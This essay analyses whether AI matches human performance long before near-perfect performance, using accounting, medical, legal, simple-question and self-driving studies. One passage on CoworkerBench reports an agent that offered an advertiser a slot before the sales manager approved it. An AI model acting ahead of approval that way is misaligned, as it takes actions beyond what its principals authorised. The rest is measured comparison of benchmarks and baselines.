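# Whether AI Reaches Human-Level Performance Well Before Perfect Performance, and How to Define the Crossover

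## Human-level, near-perfect and the gap between them

Human-level and near-perfect performance are separate standards for an artificial intelligence (AI) system. People make mistakes on most tasks, so a system can match them while still getting a good part of the work wrong. On tasks where people almost never fail, a system that matches them is already close to perfect. Whether AI reaches human level well before near-perfection therefore depends on the task, which people it is compared with, and what counts as near-perfect.

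Checkers is a rare task for which both human-level and perfect play have a clear date. A computer program won the world title in 1994. Thirteen years later, in 2007, researchers solved the game, meaning they found a way to play from the opening position that never loses. Almost no other task allows such a proof. For translation, bookkeeping or medical diagnosis, researchers have to test the system and count its mistakes.

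### Tests, scores and baselines

The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) both credit the common definition, a dataset combined with a metric, to a 2021 paper by Raji and colleagues. The dataset comes with an answer key, whose entries researchers call "ground truth" labels, though some of them are wrong.

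*New Report*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, describes accuracy as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. The error rate is the rest, so 95% accuracy means a 5% error rate. The report also distinguishes two things an accuracy figure can mean. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The difference matters near the top of the scale because a system that gets all 200 questions on a test right has 100% benchmark accuracy but may still fail the next question of the same kind.

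A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on a benchmark under stated conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, calls for a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. Well-known baselines can fall far short of that. One human figure for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, comes from a single person, the better of the annotators, who erred on 5.1% of images, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has two possible baselines: PhD-level experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and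 colleagues, 2026).

The ceiling is the highest score a faultless performer could get. It is 100% if the answer key has no errors and lower if it does, because some correct answers are then marked wrong. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted growth curves to the best AI scores over time on five benchmarks. The best-fitting curve flattens at 94% for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and at 92% for GPQA Diamond, a selected subset of GPQA. These estimates are uncertain because each rests on eight data points or fewer, and the same method put the limit for the coding benchmark HumanEval at 104%, which is impossible.

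Human parity means that an AI system performs as well as the human baseline under a stated rule. The rule matters because passing the median person is much easier than passing the 99th percentile. The crossover is the point where AI performance equals the human baseline. It can be a date or, since success rates fall as tasks get longer, a task length.

The date when AI reaches human level depends on which people it is compared with. The human range is the whole span from a beginner to the best person at a task. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a forum post that places people and AI systems on one scale of capability, estimates that the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. It forecasts that they will pass top performers in October 2027. These estimates cover only technical and scientific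 benchmarks, and sparse human data make all the dates rough, but the three-year gap between "average" and "expert" is too large to be explained by noise alone.

### A gap in score and a gap in time

Let h be the human baseline, m(t) the AI score at time t, and c the ceiling. The crossover comes when m(t) reaches h. "Well before perfect performance" can mean that h is far below c, so a system at parity still makes many mistakes. It can also mean that m(t) takes a long time to get from h to near c. The gap in score depends only on people and the test, so people could measure it before any AI system existed. The gap in time also depends on how fast AI improves after passing people.

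The marking of second-language speech gives a clean measurement of the gap in score. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) compares individual trained raters with the consensus of 80 of them. On average a rater agreed with the consensus at a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would be complete agreement, while the highest value that any scorer could reach in theory is 0.99. A program in the high 0.7s therefore outdoes the average trained person and still has plenty of room above it. (The "single-human ceiling" of the title is h, not c.)

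AI can cross a wide gap between human-level and perfect scores quickly. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study in which the company Mercor gave 12 licensed accountants four month-end bookkeeping tasks. The accountants averaged about 37%. OpenAI's model o3 passed that average in spring 2025, and by October 2026, roughly eighteen months later, recent leading models scored at or near 100%.

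Charts of AI crossing human-level performance usually omit the ceiling, c. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, which covers 1998 to 2023, sets human performance at zero and the first AI score on each benchmark at −100, so a crossover is a line rising through zero. The chart doesn't mark c, which would sit at a different height for each line. Suppose AI started from 0% on two benchmarks. A perfect score would be at about +170 on the one where people score 37%, and at about +5 on the one where they score 95%. Both lines look much the same as they pass zero, but at that point the first system still fails 63% of its tasks and the second fails 5%.

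### An invented example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that c is 100% and that an AI system's odds of success double every six months. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure: 1 at 50% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. If people score h and the target is q, the number of doublings from parity to the target is

log₂ [ (q / (1 − q)) ÷ (h / (1 − h)) ]

and half that number is the wait in years.

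If people score 37%, as Barton's accountants did, the odds of success at parity are 0.37/0.63, or about 0.59. Reaching 99% accuracy from there requires the odds to grow about 169-fold, which takes 7.4 doublings, or 3.7 years. If people score 95%, the odds only need to grow from 19 to 99, which takes 2.4 doublings, or 1.2 years. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 3.3 doublings, regardless of how well people score.

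| Human score h | Years from parity to 99% | Years from parity to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| 65% | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 0 | 1.7 |

Every row assumes the same AI system improving at the same rate, and only the people differ. Whether parity comes "well before" near-perfection therefore depends mainly on h, and even a forecaster who knew exactly how fast AI is improving would need a human score to answer the question. Faster progress would shrink all the waits in the same proportion. The size of a gap in points is also a poor guide to how long it takes to close. Going from 95% to 99% takes 1.2 years here, while going from 99% to 99.9% takes 1.7.

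Accuracy on this curve never reaches exactly 100%. Once accuracy is high, each doubling of the odds removes about half of the remaining errors, so some always remain. The time from parity to perfect performance is therefore infinite for every value of h, which makes it useless as a measure. Near-perfect performance instead means reaching a named target, such as 99% or 99.9%.

Showing that a system is near-perfect takes many attempts. In Barton's study, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 got full marks on all 20 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a system that fails one time in eight would still have about a 7% chance of doing the same. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

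The shape of the curve is less arbitrary than the numbers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The odds of success are therefore e raised to the power α(C − D). Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. When C rises linearly, the odds multiply by a fixed factor each year. At this rate, they would double about every 15 months on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and every six months on one with a slope of about 2.5.

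Ho and colleagues chose the equation for its simplicity, and real scores depart from it. A score can start well above zero because blind guessing earns 25% on four-option questions. Krakauer found that a straight line fitted the best scores on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, better than any S-curve, and a straight line, unlike an S-curve, reaches 100% on a definite date. The accounting models also improved faster than the system in the invented example. If the odds of a correct answer had doubled every six months, a system would have gone from 37% to about 82% in eighteen months.

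### When AI stalls, or the task has no top

All of this assumes that m(t) passes h and heads for c, but on some tasks it has not passed h. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six leading models on 413 questions of the kind European executives have to decide. The best models solved about half of them, under a generous definition of "solved", and human experts solved more than 90%. The gap is wider in the physical world, where robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index, an annual Stanford survey cited by Margondai and colleagues.

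If AI stalled below h, it would never reach parity, and the question of what happens after parity would not arise. But a low score on one date is weak evidence of a stall. The best model scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark appeared in late 2023, and AI passed the experts within roughly a year. According to Margondai and colleagues, AI usually takes one to two years to go from well below an expert baseline to at or above it. A convincing case that AI had stalled would require flat scores over several generations of models.

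Other tasks have no known maximum. Chess programs overtook the world champion in 1997 and have grown much stronger since, but nobody knows how far they still are from perfect play. A benchmark of solved maths problems has a top score, but research mathematics has no finite list of theorems to prove, and the human score on an unsolved problem is zero until somebody solves it. AI is already contributing to such problems: *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Barton thinks benchmarks are moving in the same direction, since some tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build and no one person could complete them without similar time and help. In such fields we can still ask whether AI has passed the best people, but "near-perfect" has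 no meaning without a known maximum.

Where a ceiling exists, there are three competing views of the evidence. The first is that AI passes people early, because people score far below the ceiling on demanding professional and academic work, as Barton's accountants did. The second is that AI passes people late on ordinary tasks, because people seldom get them wrong and models are less reliable. In Kelly and colleagues' test of simple questions, the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged only 85.8% when every repeat and close variant had to be right. The third is that most human baselines are too weak to show when a crossover happened. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images and found that 52 gave no human baseline.

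## The case that AI passes people early

The case that AI passes people early starts with the claim that skilled people often fail at long, detailed work because they overlook a footnote, use last year's figure or run out of patience. It also assumes that nothing in how developers train AI stops its progress at the level of those people. If both claims are true, a steadily improving system will pass the human baseline while it still makes plenty of mistakes, and then keep improving.

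Most people who have done a tax return know how easy it is to make mistakes, and will accept the claim about people. The claim about training needs more argument, because AI models learn largely from human writing, which contains mistakes.

### Why training need not stop at human accuracy

Suppose five people answer the same yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

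10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.942

The majority vote is right 94% of the time, although nobody in the group does better than 80%. With nine such people, the majority would be right 98% of the time. A model that learns to reproduce the majority's answers therefore has a target much more accurate than any one person in the group.

The gain shrinks when people make the same mistakes. If half of each person's errors are on questions that all five get wrong, the majority is right only about 89% of the time, and adding more people cannot raise that above 90%.

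An AI model can agree with the majority verdict of a group of experts at least as often as the individual experts do. In *APEX-Accounting*, the benchmark that supplied Barton's tasks, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) wanted an AI model to mark accounting answers, so they had three experts mark 1,687 items and used the majority verdict as the standard. The experts agreed unanimously on 1,505 items and split two to one on the other 182, so the average expert disagreed with the majority on 3.6% of items. The chosen model disagreed with it on 2.9%. The comparison is rough. It favors the experts because each expert's own vote counted toward the majority, but it also favors the model because the researchers picked it from ten candidates after tuning its instructions.

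An answer key can also be better than the people taking the test, because whoever writes a task can plant an error in it and know the right answer for certain. Benchek and colleagues built imaginary companies and kept a register of every contradiction they had planted in the files. In one task, a law firm recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as an expense when they belong on the books as an asset. The person or model taking the test has to find that error among dozens of files.

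Some training doesn't need human answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps that led to correct results more likely. This process doesn't depend on how often people solve the same problem. Tests scored this way can also measure performance beyond an expert's. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), AI agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs before hidden tests scored the programs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert's solution on 86 of 100 tasks.

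None of this guarantees that a system will surpass people, let alone soon. Reinforcement learning also depends on being able to check results. A program can check code by running it against hidden tests, but an executive's decision about a merger is harder to check because nobody can repeat the merger to see how a different choice would have turned out.

### Twelve accountants and four month-end closes

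Barton's accounting study is the clearest recent example of an early crossover. Twelve licensed accountants, with an average of about five and a half years' experience, each worked through four month-end closes, the routine in which accountants check a company's records for the month against each other and correct the books. The tasks were simplified versions of ones in APEX-Accounting. The accountants had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and submit a table of results.

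Barton had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants. But models working alone got everything right, which made it impossible to measure that help, so the published study compares accountants working without AI to the models alone.

The twelve people averaged 37%, with individual results ranging from 0% to about 90%, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 finished each of its 20 faultless attempts in under ten minutes. With so few people and such a wide range, the human average could easily be off by several points, but no plausible correction would bring it near 100%.

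On the same tasks, GPT-4o, from 2024, scored close to zero. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a few months after o3 had passed the accountants' average, and scored about 69%. Getting from the accountants' average to the top score took at most about eighteen months. GPT-5 still scored below the best accountant, so using that person's score as the bar would put the crossover after August 2025 and make the gap shorter. Some cheap and open-weight models, such as Qwen3.5-122B, still score below the average accountant.

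AI was also much cheaper. Barton put the cost at $0.21 for each marking criterion that Opus 5 met and $10.35 for each one that the accountants met, pricing their time at the median US accountant's wage. The accountants cost 49 times as much per criterion met, partly because their scores were low. If they had met every criterion in the same time, they would still have cost about 18 times as much.

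### How much weight the accounting result can bear

Mercor's experts originally wrote these tasks to make AI models fail. For the full benchmark, Benchek and colleagues started with 599 candidate tasks and kept the imaginary companies on which three leading models scored worst. The usual way to make such a task harder is to add requirements that are easy to miss. In Barton's four tasks, these requirements built on one another, so overlooking a single number could lose most of the points. For example, an accountant who gets each of ten linked steps right 90% of the time will get all ten right only 35% of the time.

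The task authors expected junior accountants to average 30% and mid-level ones 55%, so a result of 37% was no surprise to them. That result reflects the design of the test as much as the skill of the accountants. The task authors could have raised the human baseline to 60% by planting fewer traps, or lowered it to 15% by planting harder ones.

Barton concedes much of this. The post quotes a task author who considered the traps realistic but thought that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". Barton's defence is that navigating a complicated set of files is an important part of accounting, though only a part. Barton also thinks it makes sense for benchmarks to move towards work that people can't do, because that may be where AI is most valuable, just as cars are valuable because they go faster than anyone can run. That is a good reason to build very hard tests, but a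 weaker one for treating people's scores on them as the human level in accounting.

The strongest evidence against the 37% figure comes from Mercor's own quality control. Benchek and colleagues gave 20 of the original, unsimplified accounting tasks to independent experts who had never seen them and had only the instructions and the company's files. The experts' answers matched the key on 273 of 276 criteria, or about 99%. The best AI model in July 2026 met 56% of the criteria on the full benchmark.

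Both results can be true, because the people and the circumstances differed. The 20-task check was meant to find faults in the answer key, and experts doing that job probably take more time and care than participants in a study. They may also have been more senior. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, gives no human baseline because the pass rate would depend on the modellers' experience, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. Real accounts are usually reviewed. Barton's study is therefore good evidence that AI passed individual accountants working alone on unfamiliar files, but much weaker evidence that it passed accounting departments.

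Mercor also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data and expert labour to AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), it hired 30,000 contractors in a single year. A finding that AI now beats professionals on tasks like Mercor's is good advertising for its data. Barton writes that the company considered holding the results back because it feared people would misread them.

The perfect score also doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. Even if the 20 attempts were independent, they would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. But they covered only four tasks, and a model that has solved a task once will probably solve it again. To predict how Opus 5 would do on a fifth task, it is closer to the truth to treat the result as four successes out of four, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 53%.

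Scores on related work suggest that the caution is justified. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard, the same Opus 5 scores 65.8% on tasks from banking, law and consulting that take a professional several hours. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of common audit tasks, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 met every criterion in 69% of its attempts, the best result of eleven models. AI took eighteen months to go from parity to a perfect score on four medium-length tasks with clear instructions, but that doesn't show it has become near-perfect at accounting.

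### Professionals and AI on the same work

Barton's participants had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company. *Harder Than the Task*, a later paper by Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), calls what such tests leave out organisational difficulty, the trouble of getting the goal, the information and the authority to act from other people. Technical difficulty is what remains once a worker has all three. Finding an employee's service date after a merger may take only trivial arithmetic, but the answer can depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and some former employees, and these sources may disagree. Only 118 of the 522 prominent benchmarks in the paper's survey are presented as covering any organisational difficulty.

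*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), another Mercor study, tested people and AI on both sorts of difficulty. AI agents and 54 professionals did day-long jobs at a simulated company, with other AI models playing their colleagues. On the 27 tasks where both faced the same checks, the average agent beat the professionals by 26 percentage points on technical checks. It led by 21 points on organisational checks, excluding those about discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. On the discretion and fairness checks, its lead was 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero. The professionals trailed even though they had an AI assistant on 126 of their 186 workdays.

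The best agent, OpenAI's Astra 6.2, outscored the professionals on every kind of check but was still far from perfect, as the early view predicts. On a single attempt, it completed 68% of the benchmark's workdays without failing a check, and it succeeded on all three attempts at only half of the tasks. In one failed run, it rebuilt a television schedule correctly and told everyone who needed to know, but offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it.

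The setting put the professionals at a disadvantage, though, as Barres and colleagues acknowledge. They were working in a company they didn't know, with a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. Afterwards, participants explained 286 of the checks they had missed, and for 204 of them they thought they would or probably would have done the right thing in their own jobs. Those working without an assistant met 39.6% of checks. If the same share of their misses came from the setting, they would meet about 83% in their own jobs, slightly more than the roughly 79% that the average agent met across the whole benchmark. That estimate is generous, since participants were judging what they themselves would have done, and it compares different sets of tasks. Still, the unfamiliar setting could account for most or all of the average agent's lead.

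Medicine provides a comparison from outside Mercor. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, April 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with doctors, in part on 76 real emergency cases. The model worked from the electronic records and the limited information that the physicians had at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Other physicians then rated the diagnoses without knowing whose they were. At triage, when a patient has just arrived, o1 gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two experienced physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

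AI was ahead here even though it missed a third of the cases. It is unclear how far that is from the best achievable score, because the triage record may not contain enough information for anyone to name the disease.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* raises the strong objection that text-only comparisons of this type handicap physicians by making them compete in a format that favors the AI. Doctors normally see the patient, ask questions and notice things that nobody wrote down. Using real emergency records answers the complaint that written test cases are too tidy, but a physician reading a record still can't examine the patient. Brodeur and colleagues accept that their results cover only reasoning from text, and they call for trials with patients.

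AI was still far behind people on work that depends on images at about the time it passed the accountants. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested diagnosis from medical scans on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best AI model, GPT-5, 30%. GPT-5 had scored nearly twice the accountants' average on Barton's tasks. Newer models may well do better than these September 2025 results, but they show that the same model can outperform professionals in one field and do worse than trainees in another.

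People also kept a wide lead over AI on the executive decisions in the more recent *EuroExec* (August 2026). An answer counted as solved if it met 60% of a checklist and scored three out of five for quality. This lenient scoring raises the human baseline towards a perfect score, just as the strict scoring in Barton's study lowered it. But it can't explain why AI did so much worse than people under the same rule.

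In law, people's departures from the answer key may not always be mistakes. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which the legal scholar Eric Posner described experiments on judges and AI models. When asked which jurisdiction's law applied to a complex case, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules without a mistake. In a war crimes case, the judges, unlike the models, gave some weight to how sympathetic the defendant was. A test that marks strict rule-following as correct would put AI well ahead in both cases. Posner thinks the models' strictness may be a weakness, because law students apply rules in the same rigid way and few people would want them as judges.

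## The case that people are already near-perfect at ordinary tasks

People seldom fail at most of what they do in a day, such as counting the cups on a table, reading a street sign or stopping at a red light. A system has to be near-perfect at these tasks just to match people. They are much easier than the jobs that trained people often get wrong, such as closing a company's books, diagnosing a patient from a chart or working out which state's law applies.

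If people fail at a task once in a thousand attempts, even a system with 99% accuracy fails ten times as often as they do. To match them, it has to eliminate nine-tenths of its mistakes and reach 99.9% accuracy.

The view also concerns the kind of mistakes a system makes. Suppose two clerks are both right 97% of the time, but one fails only on questions anyone would find hard, while the other occasionally miscounts four objects. The second clerk is harder to work with because colleagues can't guess which answers need checking. Similarly, a system could match people's average accuracy and still be less dependable.

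### Scoring every attempt

Kelly and colleagues designed their test of simple questions, Humanity's First Exam, to expose failures of this sort. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants that need the same skill. Models must, for example, count how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers kept only questions that were easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a leading model look absurd if it failed.

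They put every prompt to 18 models six times, without tools such as search or code. If a model answers a prompt n times and r of the answers are right, two measures summarise the result:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(r, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, or zero if b is larger than a. If k answers are picked at random from the n, pass@k is the chance that at least one is right, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. When k is 1, both equal r/n, which is ordinary accuracy.

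If a model gets five of six answers right, its pass@1 is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the answers include a right one, but its pass^4 is only 33%, because just 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain only right answers.

Kelly and colleagues' strictest score is the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when it answers each of the four prompts in a family four times. They calculate it by multiplying the four prompts' pass^4 scores. The table compares each model's average on this score with what it would get if its sixteen attempts were independent.

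| Model | One attempt | All 16 right, if independent | All 16 right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |

The first five rows show the top five models, which average about 97% on one attempt and 85.8% on the strict score, which requires success on all sixteen attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, in twelfth place, trails the leader by less than 7 points on one attempt and by 29 points on the strict score.

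If errors were independent, 97% accuracy would give a strict score of 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The models do better than that because a model that gets a prompt wrong once tends to get it wrong again. If a model always repeated its answer to a given prompt, and its mistakes on different prompts were unrelated, it would have four chances to fail in each family instead of sixteen. Then 97% accuracy would give 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The measured average is much closer to 89% than to 61%.

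The clustering hardly extends to near-copies of a question. For the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families where a model failed at all, it failed on only one prompt and got the other three right on all six attempts. Different models often fail on the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt. The models got that prompt wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three prompts combined.

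Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and fail mostly because they use it inconsistently. The 12 best models solved between 99.3% and 100% of families at least once, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because a family counts as solved if one answer in sixteen is right. A model that miscounts the objects in one picture every time still gets full credit for the family if it counts those in a similar picture correctly.

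The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, performs consistently when given the same prompt repeatedly. It got 97.9% of prompts right at least once in four attempts, and 97.5% right on all four. It almost always gets the same dozen or so prompts wrong, which makes it fail about ten families. Fixed mistakes like these are easier to find by testing than random ones, but asking again doesn't help. Averaged over all 18 models, prompts that a model never got right account for roughly half of the shortfall in the strict score, and variation between attempts accounts for the rest.

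### How people did on the same questions

The human results count against the claim that people are near-perfect at simple tasks. Four people answered each original question once, at their own pace, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Individuals were right 80.3% of the time on the 315 candidate questions and 90.8% of the time on the 136 kept for the final test. On those 136, 12 of the 18 models scored higher than 90.8% on a single attempt.

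Even the 90.8% figure probably overstates people's accuracy, because the researchers discarded every question that fewer than three of the four people answered correctly. If the remaining questions were all equally hard and people's true accuracy on them was 87%, selecting them for having three or four correct answers would raise the measured accuracy to 90.8%. It would also produce the split the researchers found, with all four people right on 86 questions and three right on the other 50. Four people all answering a question correctly is therefore weak evidence that nobody would get it wrong.

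A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers on the candidate questions to the person rather than the question. Some of the mistakes look just like a model's. For example, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. About 8% of the models' wrong answers came from accepting a false premise of this kind or solving the well-known version of a puzzle whose details had changed. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

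The evidence is much stronger for the other part of the view, that AI fails in different places from people. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions, at 76%, and best on questions about pictures, at 84%. The models averaged 98% on the first group and 83% on the second. People and models were given different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better. Misreading a picture caused about 73% of the models' wrong answers.

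The models averaged 89% on the 86 questions that all four people solved and 93% on the other 50, so the questions that people found easy were no easier for the models. Knowing which questions people find easy therefore doesn't help predict which ones a model will get wrong. This is a real drawback of using AI, even when the model has the higher average.

Nobody has measured people's strict score, because each person answered an original question only once and never saw its variants. If people made the same mistakes each time they retried a question but made unrelated mistakes on different variants, 90.8% accuracy would give a strict score of 68%. If every attempt were independent, it would give 21%. The score could be higher than either figure if a few careless participants made most of the mistakes, since the others would be right nearly every time. The top five models may well be more consistent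 than real people at these questions, even though they fall short of a perfect score.

Kelly and colleagues also picked questions that AI gets wrong. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and each variant qualified only if at least one of seven models failed it. The failure rates therefore describe known weak spots and don't measure the chance that a model will fail an ordinary request. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the researchers can't have chosen questions because those models failed them. But the new models often come from the same companies as the old ones and may share their weaknesses.

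Models are also closing the gap quickly. The strict failure rate fell from 16.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 7.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 50.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 26.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. More reasoning before answering helps much more with text than with pictures. When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 points on vision.

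### A visual test with a wide human lead

The best current evidence for a large human advantage comes from vision. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI and its partner Elorian released Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning about images and videos. A group of 20 people scored 93.1%, while the best model at the time, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Gemini 4 Argon has since scored 55.4% on the Scale Labs leaderboard, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra is well within the margin of error of about 4 points.

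Twenty people are too few to measure the human score precisely, but no plausible error would close a gap of 38 points. The best model fails more than six times as often as people do. But both models scored above 94% on a single attempt at Humanity's First Exam, where people scored lower. AI is already ahead of people on some tasks that people find simple and far behind on others, so a result on one simple test is a poor predictor of the result on another.

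People miss about one item in fourteen on this test, so they aren't near-perfect at it either. But on the invented curve used earlier, a system would need only about 1.4 years to get from their 93.1% to 99%, compared with 3.7 years from the accountants' 37%.

### Driving, where people seldom fail

The human baseline is much stricter in driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, estimates that human drivers on the same streets have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. If each mile counts as a separate task, people succeed 99.9996% of the time.

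But the number of nines depends heavily on the unit. Someone who drove 10,000 miles a year at that crash rate would be close to perfect on any given mile, but would have only about a 96% chance of getting through the year without an injury crash. The ratio of AI's crash rate per mile to people's doesn't have this problem, so it better measures how far AI is ahead or behind.

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than human drivers. Their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 0.01 per million miles, 95% lower than the human rate of 0.21.

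Waymo's success rate per mile is only about 0.0003 percentage points higher than people's, but over the distance Waymo has driven, that comes to 841 fewer injury crashes. So even where people succeed almost every time, a system can do much better on what matters, the number of failures. It can also keep failing. Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes over those miles.

Waymo built the human baseline from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the areas where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, it gave more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. That adjustment favours Waymo, but without it Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo made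 no such adjustment to the figures for serious injuries.

The size of the advantage depends on the type of crash. The table shows injury crashes over the whole 271.3 million miles.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
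| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so an independent check matters. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. In those years driverless-car companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while people often didn't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that a reasonable person would have, or might have, in about 22% of the driverless incidents they studied across all companies.

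By this count Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and people had 4.06, so Waymo had 68% fewer. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although the two comparisons handle unreported crashes quite differently. Part of the injury result doesn't reflect driving skill, because about half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside to injure. Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% lower than people's in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

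AI drivers fail differently from people, as models do on simple questions, but in driving the difference mostly favours AI. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Eric Teoh, the study's lead author, says Waymo's cars don't get drunk or distracted and have never run off the road into trees. A single strange or shocking failure can still outweigh a good average in the public's mind. According to Teoh and colleagues, two notorious crashes shut down driverless programmes, one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and another in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

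Many of Waymo's remaining crashes aren't failures by the AI. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes they counted, and in 28 of them it was standing still. In two-vehicle rear-end collisions, the other driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit the other car twice. Even a faultless driver would be in some crashes while sharing the road with other people, so perfect driving should not be defined as zero crashes.

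The driving record also suggests that a long time can pass between human-level and perfect performance. Teoh and Kidd found in 2017 that cars from Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, crashed 64% less often than human drivers. The later figure of 68% is only slightly better. Comparing the two figures understates the progress, because the early cars had test drivers aboard to take over, and Waymo has since removed them and expanded to more places. But on this measure AI has been ahead of the average driver for about nine years and is still some way from the best achievable record.

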